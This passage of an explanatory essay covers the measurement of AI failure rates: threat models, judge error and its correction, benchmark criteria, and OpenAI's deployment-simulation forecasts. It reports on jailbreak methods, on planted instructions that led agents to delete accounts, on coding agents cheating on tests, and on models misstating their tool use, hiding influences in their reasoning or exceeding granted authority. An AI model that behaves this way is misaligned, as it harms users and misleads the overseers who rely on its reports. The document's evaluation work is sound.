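F(n | B, E, A) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Claude Fable 5.1's 60% result in conversations about suicide and self-harm fits this notation. The interaction is a whole conversation, B is at least one unacceptable reply, and E is a set of conversations with simulated users, none of whom attack the model, though some push hard. The estimate of p is therefore 40%, compared with 6% for the claude.ai configuration. For Waymo, the interaction is a mile of driving, and p for an injury crash is about 0.00000067.

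### The probabilistic threat model

Researchers who study attacks on language models have arrived at nearly the same quantity. In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker can reach and what counts as a successful attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper mainly about jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse), adds probability to this idea by defining a *probabilistic threat model* with three components, (s, D, C).

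The success criterion s takes a request and the system's reply, and gives 1 if the reply is undesirable and 0 if it isn't. It represents the correct verdict, such as the one an expert would reach by applying a company's policy. Testers normally have to approximate it with a fallible judge. The goal distribution D describes what attackers want, such as instructions for making a phishing website, and how often they want it. The conditions C cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, such as whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target system or has to use another model.

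With these in place, the paper can define the true value that an attack success rate estimates. For one attempt per goal, it is

α = P[ s( L(τ(G); φ); G ) = 1 ], with G drawn from D

An attacker picks a goal G and rewrites it as an attack, τ(G). The system L, in configuration φ, replies to the attack, and the check s compares the reply with the original goal. The "attack success probability" α is the chance that s returns 1, meaning that the attack succeeded.

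Changing the mix of goals in D can change α even if the system stays the same. Suppose that attacks on a model succeed 2% of the time when the goal is phishing and 10% of the time when it is malware. Then α is 6% if attacks are split equally between the two goals, but 2.8% if 90% aim for phishing and the rest for malware.

A threat model can also be exact but useless. The paper's example is a criterion that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two people would get the same count, but that count would have nothing to do with safety.

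### Averaging over scenarios

He and colleagues start from robots and driverless cars, and their formula is more general. They define residual risk as an average over everything that might happen:

residual risk = Σ P(x; φ, π) × f(x), summed over all scenarios x

A scenario x is a sequence of events, such as a drive across town in which a cyclist swerves. P(x; φ, π) is its probability, given how the system behaves (φ) and how its surroundings behave (π). The function f(x) assigns a value to the outcome. If f is 1 for an unsafe scenario and 0 for a safe one, the residual risk is the failure rate.

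F is a special case of this formula. If each scenario is one interaction and f is 1 when B occurs, the sum gives p. If each scenario is a run of n interactions and f is 1 when B occurs at least once, the sum gives F(n | B, E, A).

| Part of F | Probabilistic threat model | Scenario formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | φ, the system's settings | φ, the system's dynamics |
| Behaviour B | Success criterion s | Assessment f |
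| Environment E | No separate symbol; part of C | π, naturalistic variables |
| Adversary A | Goals D and conditions C | π, adversarial variables |
| Interactions n | The rule for combining attempts | The length of a scenario x |

He and colleagues split π in two because some variables react to the system and others don't. Naturalistic variables, such as the weather, follow much the same distribution whatever the system does. Adversarial variables respond to it, as when someone actively tries to defeat its safety measures. Past averages don't reliably predict what such a person will do, so the paper suggests assuming the worst reasonable behaviour, within limits set by laws and by knowledge of the field. An evaluator who specifies A for a chatbot faces the same problem, because next month's attackers may try harder than last month's.

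The paper's goal is to prove that residual risk is below some threshold θ. The traditional alternative is to prove that f(x) = 0 in every scenario, which He and colleagues consider impractical for complex systems. As far as they know, nobody has shown that a driverless car will never crash. The threshold approach requires someone to choose θ. For driverless cars, they mention a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey would accept.

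It is much less clear that anyone could prove such a bound for a chatbot. A proof needs a trustworthy P(x), and there are long records of weather and traffic but no comparable record of what people will type into a new product.

### An invented example

Suppose a phone company runs a support chatbot, and B is revealing one customer's account data to another person. The figures here are invented. The chatbot does this in 1 of 100,000 ordinary conversations, and in 1 of 200 conversations with someone who is trying to extract data. Over 1,000 independent conversations,

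ordinary users: F = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

hostile users: F = 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or about 99%

The model, system prompt and filters are the same in both cases. The company's sales staff could truthfully say that 99.999% of ordinary conversations are leak-free, and its security staff that a thousand hostile conversations will almost certainly produce at least one leak. If either group called the chatbot only "safe" or "unsafe", the other could reasonably object.

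Independence is an optimistic assumption for the hostile users, because someone who finds a trick that works will use it again and may post it online.

F is only the chance of at least one leak, so it also leaves out how many leaks to expect. The expected number is n × p, which is 0.01 for the ordinary users and 5 for the hostile ones. A company that has to compensate every affected customer needs that number as well as F.

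### Adding severity

The usual way to combine failures of different severity is *expected harm*. If behaviour i has per-interaction rate pᵢ and severity wᵢ, then

expected harm per interaction = Σ pᵢ × wᵢ

and n interactions have n times as much. The formula uses rates instead of F because a second leak does harm too. It is also what He and colleagues' formula gives if f(x) is the amount of harm in a scenario instead of a 0 or a 1.

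If the same chatbot misquotes the cancellation fee in 1 of 500 ordinary conversations, the company would expect 200 wrong fees and one leak in 100,000 conversations. If a wrong fee counts as one unit of harm and a leak as 20, wrong fees account for 91% of the total, and the company should fix those first, but they account for only 9% if a leak counts as 2,000 units. As with the revealed addresses and the dangerous medical answers, testing can't determine how much harm a leak should count as relative to a wrong fee.

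The sum also assumes, less obviously, that a one-in-a-million chance of a million units of harm is equivalent to one unit of harm for certain. An insurance company with many small policies might accept that, but many people would not if the million units were an irreversible disaster.

Sometimes the weights don't change which option comes out safer. Waymo's cars do better than the human benchmark on both injury crashes overall and serious ones, so any positive weights will favour them. The weights only change the size of the advantage, from 82% if all injury crashes count equally to about 95% if only the serious ones count. Results for language models are rarely this consistent across severity levels, so it is better to publish the separate rates along with any weighted total and let readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

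### Failures that nobody named

A serious objection to this definition of safety is that F covers only the failures someone thought to name. A system could have a tiny F for every B on a long list and still do something terrible that isn't on it.

Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes shows how a crash rate can miss a hazard. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Yet Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes. A car that drives past the cones into a construction zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crashes, so it very slightly lowers the crash rate.

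Research on AI measurement has gaps of this kind too. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) reviewed 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, from 257 papers. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. For each type of harm, researchers had usually considered only a narrow set of hazards (conditions that could lead to it). Most measures covered only a model or its output, although harm can also come from parts that each work as intended but interact badly. The review left out robots and vehicles, and it collected papers only until early 2024, so newer work may have filled some of the gaps.

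A specification at least makes an omission visible. Readers can see that "crashes with a reported injury" does not cover driving into a closed lane, which they could not tell from "our cars are safe". Once someone notices the gap, evaluators can define a new B and start counting. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a recall notice that lists at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more soon after Waymo updated its software to reduce them. Turning those counts into a rate would also require a measure of exposure. The most useful would probably be the number of closed lanes the cars came to, much as IEC 61508 counts failures per use for equipment that people seldom need.

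This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it only helps with failures that some reader can think of.

A specification leaves out any failure that nobody has imagined, and its readers won't notice the omission. Evaluators can widen B to "anything an expert would call harmful", which catches more failures, but experts will disagree about what qualifies, making the count less reliable. Evaluators can also look for failures without measuring them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* exempts this kind of red teaming from its criticisms because finding "unknown unknowns" is useful even if it doesn't produce a percentage. Evaluators can then use each failure they find as a B in the next round of measurement.

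## Behaviour: defining and detecting the event that counts

To estimate F(n | B, E, A), an evaluator has to turn a worry such as "the chatbot might spread misinformation" into an event B that can be counted because it either happens in an interaction or doesn't. This takes a concept, a written criterion, a set of test items and a judge, and the final percentage depends on all four.

### From a worry to a count

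The *concept* is the concern stated in ordinary words, such as "the model writes harmful fake news." Two people can agree on that wording and still disagree about whether a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla counts as harmful fake news.

The *criterion* is a written rule for which replies count. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives one for replies to harmful requests. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a reply counts if the model agrees and gives steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For milder requests, such as those for fake news or insults, a reply counts only if it could plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. Refusals and off-topic answers never count. One model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce, and that reply didn't count either.

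The *test items* are the inputs that give the behaviour a chance to occur, such as 50 requests for fake news stories. The *judge* then applies the criterion to each reply.

A more accurate judge can't fix a criterion that fails to capture the concept. The same criterion can also require different tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which needs one definition but separate test items in English and French.

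Researchers often don't define what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the judging model to determine what was harmful. One such model is simply told to rate a text's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

### Same replies, different rates

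To see how much the judge matters, Wan and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older models from Meta, using an automated attack that adds a string of characters to the request. They then ran eight judges from published papers on the same 1,040 replies, and the first author labelled every reply by hand. These are some of the resulting failure rates:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
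| Hand labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Llama 3 fails less than half as often as Llama 2 when scored by the HarmBench classifier, but more than twice as often when scored by OpenAI Moderation. The hand labels show little difference between the two models.

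Some of these disagreements are plain errors. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that were not flagged in the hand labels, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool is given only the reply, and a refusal to discuss bombs still mentions them. Other disagreements seem to come from different ideas of harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two treated it as parody.

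The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies (89%), but failures were so rare that the 112 disputed replies far outnumbered the 48 that the hand labels counted as failures. The failure rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge's scores from 1 to 5 gave a rate of 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counted as a failure and 1.3% if only a 5 did. The hand labels are a reference point, but they come from a single person and may contain errors.

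A cleaner case of two reasonable criteria comes from Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. The question is whether a model's written reasoning admits what influenced its answer, which matters to anyone who reads that reasoning to check on the model. Young gave 12 models exam questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

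- A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave 74.4%.
- The same search, with a panel of three language models to decide the cases it missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which was meant to count a hint only if it served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

A student who writes "the professor favours B" and then gives an unrelated argument for B has mentioned the hint without presenting it as a reason. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the phrase search with the panel counted 97.3% of cases and Sonnet counted 53.9%. Only the search and panel counted 883 of these cases, while only Sonnet counted two. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided, so Sonnet probably applied a stricter criterion. The choice of method also affects how the 12 models rank, since Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet.

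Both criteria are valid, but they serve different purposes. A mention is enough for someone searching reasoning for traces of outside influence, but an honest explanation of the answer requires more. Readers can't tell from a headline such as "70% of reasoning is faithful" which criterion the evaluator used.

### What 210 benchmarks count

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Cheng Yu and colleagues examined these choices in 210 benchmarks. They searched a preprint library and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers that combined the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They read the papers in batches until they stopped finding new methods, which happened after 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding.

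Stopping at this point, called saturation, is a good way to find the range of methods in use, but it is less good for estimating percentages because it doesn't make the sample representative. Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indications of a trend.

Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 81% cover only known risks, usually with predetermined prompts. Just two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Only 38% ground their definitions or measures in an outside framework, such as a regulation or an established social standard. In the rest, "harmful" may mean little more than what the benchmark's designers had in mind.

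The review also criticises the 79% of benchmarks that mainly or only report the share of replies that pass or fail. I don't think this is a fault in itself, because F requires a yes-or-no event. It becomes a problem when one verdict covers both trivial and serious failures, which an evaluator can avoid by defining a separate B for each level of severity.

That requires meaningful severity levels. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify them on principled grounds. The other 22 rely on their designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason at all. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers cite a source for their levels, and point to cybersecurity and trauma medicine, which have long had standard severity scales. They also want designers to explain whether each step between levels adds the same amount of harm,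 multiplies it, or crosses a threshold into catastrophe.

Their own test, on conversations about teenagers' mental health, shows why the distance between levels matters. They took four levels, numbered 0 to 3, from a clinical assessment tool and used expert judgement to convert them to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level therefore counts ten times as much as level 1, rather than three times as much under the original numbers. A calculation of expected harm needs weights of this kind.

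They also ask designers to say whose values decide what counts as harm. In a study they discuss, men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did. A majority vote would have hidden that difference, along with the views of any smaller group more exposed to the harm.

### Test items that miss the behaviour

A sound criterion doesn't help if the test items never give the system a chance to break it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al.) identifies this problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 categories of behaviour that AI companies prohibit. Even without a jailbreak, models "failed" on 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and on 80% to 94% in some categories.

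One prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Another asks how the paid subscriptions on adult websites work. Any reasonable reading of the companies' rules would allow answering both.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten prompts in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited political campaigning, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that two prompts were clearly harmless, seven were borderline, and complying with one would clearly break the policy. That prompt was a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

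Most of the other prompts begin with "Can you" and leave out details a model would need. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 replied that it could and requested more information. It seems to have interpreted "campaign" as a marketing campaign, because the prompt never mentions politics. When asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, it produced a template with blanks for the candidate's name and office.

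The earlier study concluded that jailbreaks succeeded especially often in this category, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. That conclusion doesn't follow if nine of the ten prompts don't clearly ask for anything prohibited. Some of the borderline prompts could be defended, since the policy also barred users from "facilitating" campaigning, and even vague advice might qualify. But the designers needed to include such advice in a written criterion before counting any results.

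### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the criterion and the test items are both sound. The judge will still get some replies wrong, and the effect on the measured rate follows a simple formula. It needs three quantities:

- α is the true failure rate, the share of replies that really meet the criterion.
- TPR, the *true positive rate*, is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of acceptable replies that the judge flags by mistake.

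Real failures make up a share α of all replies, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Acceptable replies make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two kinds of flag gives the rate that the evaluator will see on average:

observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Both systems in their example have a true failure rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the average observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply the following error rates:

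| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge flags system B's replies more readily, so it catches more real failures and raises more false alarms. Accuracy stays the same because the two changes cancel out, but the observed rate goes up.

A judge's error rates can differ between real models. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attacks on Claude Haiku a lower success rate than attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a ChatGPT judge gave them a higher one (64% against 36%). Readers can't detect this problem from a judge's overall accuracy alone, so they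 need its true positive rate and false positive rate for each system.

### Correcting the measured rate

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. It requires a judge that does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because otherwise TPR is no larger than FPR. It also requires people to label a sample of replies by hand to estimate both error rates.

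The correction works badly when failures are rarer than false alarms. Suppose that a system fails once in 1,000 replies, and that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Among 10,000 replies there are 10 real failures, and the judge catches nine. There are also 9,990 acceptable replies, and the judge flags about 100 of them. The observed rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. The formula recovers the true rate if the evaluator knows the FPR exactly, but a small error in the FPR ruins the result:

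| FPR that the evaluator assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimated false positive rate (FPR) is enough to double the answer or make it negative, and larger errors are normal. A sample of 1,000 hand-labelled acceptable replies should produce about ten false alarms, give or take three, so the estimated FPR could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

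Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. If p is the observed rate, n the number of replies judged, m₀ the number of acceptable replies with hand labels and m₁ the number of failures with hand labels, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

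When α is tiny, α² is close to zero, so uncertainty about the TPR hardly matters. But (1 − α)² is close to one, so uncertainty about false alarms counts almost in full. Running the judge on more replies doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because n appears only in the first term. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their labelling effort on acceptable replies. Alternatively, people could check every reply the judge flags, which is 109 replies in the example. This removes the false alarms, so the only remaining errors are the failures the judge missed.

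*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that experts who review false alarms typically find material close to the limits of the policy, and rarely anything entirely innocent. A rate inflated by false alarms may therefore still track something users dislike, though it isn't the behaviour in the criterion.

Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies every other error when the difference is small. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a judge marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. The difference was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and dividing by 0.09 makes any error about eleven times larger. Fiedler also found a case in which measuring the judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another to save money produced a confident result in favour of the worse model.

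No correction helps when a poor judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge flagged no defects. When the observed rate is zero, the correction formula gives zero or less, however many defects the judge missed.

### Why refusal is a poor stand-in for safety

Many evaluators simplify the judge's job by counting any reply that isn't a refusal as a failure. A program can do this by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The common list of 37 phrases that Wan and colleagues reproduce also includes "never" and "is not", so the program would count complete instructions for a scam as a refusal if they contained "never".

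A reply can also be harmless without being a refusal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three models, and translated the replies back into English. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful. The figure was 2.7% with a judge that also considered how specific and convincing the replies were. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 just translated the request. When asked for a letter with false accusations against an employee, for example, the model returned a sentence describing such a letter.

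An agent can say it won't send money and still send it, so a refusal does not make its behaviour safe. ASB, a benchmark for attacks on agents, counts an attack as successful when the agent uses a harmful tool. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the agent also refused in 5% to 28% of these successful attacks.

### Competence, restraint and resistance

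Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong measure for agents. Refusing works for a chatbot asked to write instructions for a crime, because the harm is in the text. But when an agent deletes a customer's account, the command may look the same whether or not the user authorised it. The harm depends on whether the agent exceeded its authority and on who was really giving the instructions.

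They replace the single question "did it refuse?" with three properties. Suppose that someone asks an agent to remove duplicate pictures from a folder of holiday photos:

| Property | What it requires | How the agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The action does what the user intended | It refuses, or removes nothing |
| Restraint | The action stays within the authority the user granted | It removes duplicates from the whole account |
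| Resistance | The action doesn't follow an attacker's instructions | It obeys text hidden in a file and emails the photos to a stranger |

Li and Zhao say an action has "action alignment" if it meets all three requirements. The usual score depends only on whether the agent refused and whether the request was malicious. If one agent cleans up the folder and another cleans up the whole account, neither has refused a harmless request, so both get full marks. No score that uses only those two facts can detect a lack of restraint.

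Agents often seem to use more authority than they need, even without an attacker. In one study that Li and Zhao cite, agents kept to the minimum throughout on fewer than 15% of requests. Training a model to reject attacks can also make things worse. In another study, a document contained planted instructions to delete a user's account as part of "QA testing". The original model refused, but a version with extra training against such attacks obeyed instructions of this kind 78% of the time, apparently because they lacked the wording it had learned to reject. Versions with this training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Much of this evidence comes from Li and Zhao's own earlier work.

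Li and Zhao go further and claim that training can never make an agent's actions safe, because the text a model reads doesn't contain the user's grant of authority. That seems too strong, since a developer can write the permissions into the system prompt. Their case for separate measurements doesn't depend on this claim. An evaluator can define a different B for each property and measure its rate separately. An agent that refuses everything would then have perfect restraint and resistance but no competence.

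Restraint is the hardest of the three to score, because the evaluator needs a record of what the user authorised. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem for open-ended tasks. A user who tells an agent to "tidy up my inbox" has probably not decided whether that includes deleting an old message from a lawyer.

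## Deployment environment: where and how the system is used

The same model can teach children fractions, answer a bank's customers and edit a company's code, and it will probably fail at a different rate in each job. In F(n | B, E, A), the environment E covers who uses the system, what they ask it to do, and the data, software and other agents it interacts with. The system prompt, tools and filters strictly belong to the system configuration, but a company that deploys a model chooses all of these together, and someone who tests the model alone usually knows none of them.

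### What a deployment fixes

The mix of requests affects the rate in the same way as the mix of attackers' goals does. If requests of type k make up a share wₖ of all interactions, and the system fails in a fraction pₖ of them, the overall rate per interaction is

p = Σ wₖ × pₖ

Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of 10,000 conversations about homework and in 1 of 50 conversations with someone in distress. In a homework app where 1 in 1,000 conversations involves distress, the overall failure rate p is about 0.012%. In a companionship app where 1 in 10 involves distress and the rest fail at the homework rate, p for the same chatbot is about 0.21%, which is 17 times as high.

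The mix of uses also changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and its successor. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt during those periods, so changes in use may not account for all of the variation.

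Instructions can greatly change a system's failure rate. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate in long conversations about self-harm was 6% with claude.ai's system prompt and 40% without it. A single sentence can also raise the rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told coding agents not to cheat on tests. When the instructions also included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

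Tools and permissions determine which failures are possible. A chatbot without a web browser can't misuse one, and an agent that can only read a database can't corrupt it. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often set off misbehaviour, so a test in which every tool works may make a system look safer than it is. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the set-up of the machines running a test can change a coding agent's score by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. Those scores measure capability, but safety tests for agents run on the same kind of machinery, so their results could be affected too.

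Longer interactions give a system more chances to go wrong, yet 68% of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review use single-turn tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access for a limited group.

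Filters and human overseers should lower the failure rate, but their effect has to be checked. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden changes to the database in 11.1% of episodes. Adding steps that verified actions, corrected them or safely ended the task did not significantly reduce that share. This may be because the safeguards worked from a summary that omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication, which led them to reject valid requests.

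The same goes for the people around a system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every deployment.

### Why a model's score does not transfer

A model's test score is also a weighted sum, but the tester picked the weights and the configuration:

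tested rate = Σ vₖ × pₖ

deployed rate = Σ wₖ × p′ₖ

Here vₖ is the share of request type k in the test, wₖ is its share in the product, and p′ₖ is its failure rate after the company adds its own system prompt, tools and filters.

If only the mix of requests differs, and the developer publishes a separate rate for each type, a buyer can recalculate the overall rate using the share of each type among their own customers' requests. This doesn't correct for the change from pₖ to p′ₖ, which someone has to measure on the finished system. The product may also attract types of requests that the test didn't include.

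In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose the rule that a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. In their hypothetical example, a robot passes a large set of simulated tests but makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulation assumed an idealised gripper and a perfectly regular clock. More simulated runs would not help, since each would share the same two assumptions.

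### Replaying real conversations

Instead of inventing an environment, a developer with an existing product can borrow one. Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had with an older model and had a newer model continue them. They call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
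2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI judge and count the replies it assigns to each category of misbehaviour. The share in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare.

An interaction here is a single reply, and the forecast estimates F(1 | B, E, A) for each category B. E comes from the old model's traffic, which includes messages from any attackers among its users.

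The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Enterprise accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results leave out much of what people do with OpenAI's models.

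For GPT-5.4, the team settled its final forecasts after the release but before any of its members had looked at the real rates. These are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
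| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The study measures each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller, which allows comparison across rates of very different sizes. Half of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate. The forecast for extremism was off by a factor of 3.5. By far the largest error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

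A developer deciding whether to release a model may care mainly about which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared simulation's predictions of such changes with those of OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. That test covers nine of the categories, and over three releases the real rate in one of those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%), though 13 cases is a small sample. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the test gave every model a failure rate of 0.0% and so predicted no change. Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

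Simulation had mixed results in predicting the size of the failure rate. It beat the simplest forecast, that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one, in 11 of 20 categories. But the team had preregistered a stricter comparison, using a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the real counts. Simulation did slightly worse on that score on average, and the test did not support the claim that it forecasts better (p = 0.66). Its forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking accounted for most of the shortfall.

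Simulation did better than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this test as confirmation because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts baseline after seeing the results.

Simulation seems worth running when rates change substantially. It beat the "no change" forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, which is a reason to run the simulation anyway.

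### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Differences between GPT-5.4's replayed and real replies in its own conversations must come from the conditions, while differences between its replayed replies to the two sets of conversations must come from the conversations themselves.

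The largest errors came mostly from reproducing the deployment conditions imperfectly. A perfect reproduction would have cut the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Users changed surprisingly little between versions, but these were successive versions of one chatbot. It would be unwise to assume the same for a new product, or for a model that can do something its predecessor couldn't.

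The automated audit has a better record so far, though a short one. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in these deployments. A replay would have revealed it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this one success is little evidence of how well the audit would find rare behaviours. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't turn up in a replay of one million.

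### Agents with tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, servers and earlier actions. It is often impossible to recreate all of these exactly for a test, but running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could look up what had happened in the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from the same date, search a database of past tool results, and read from network services without changing anything. To check realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator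 had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the study gives forecasts but no real rates to check them against. A stronger judge might also notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

### What outsiders can do

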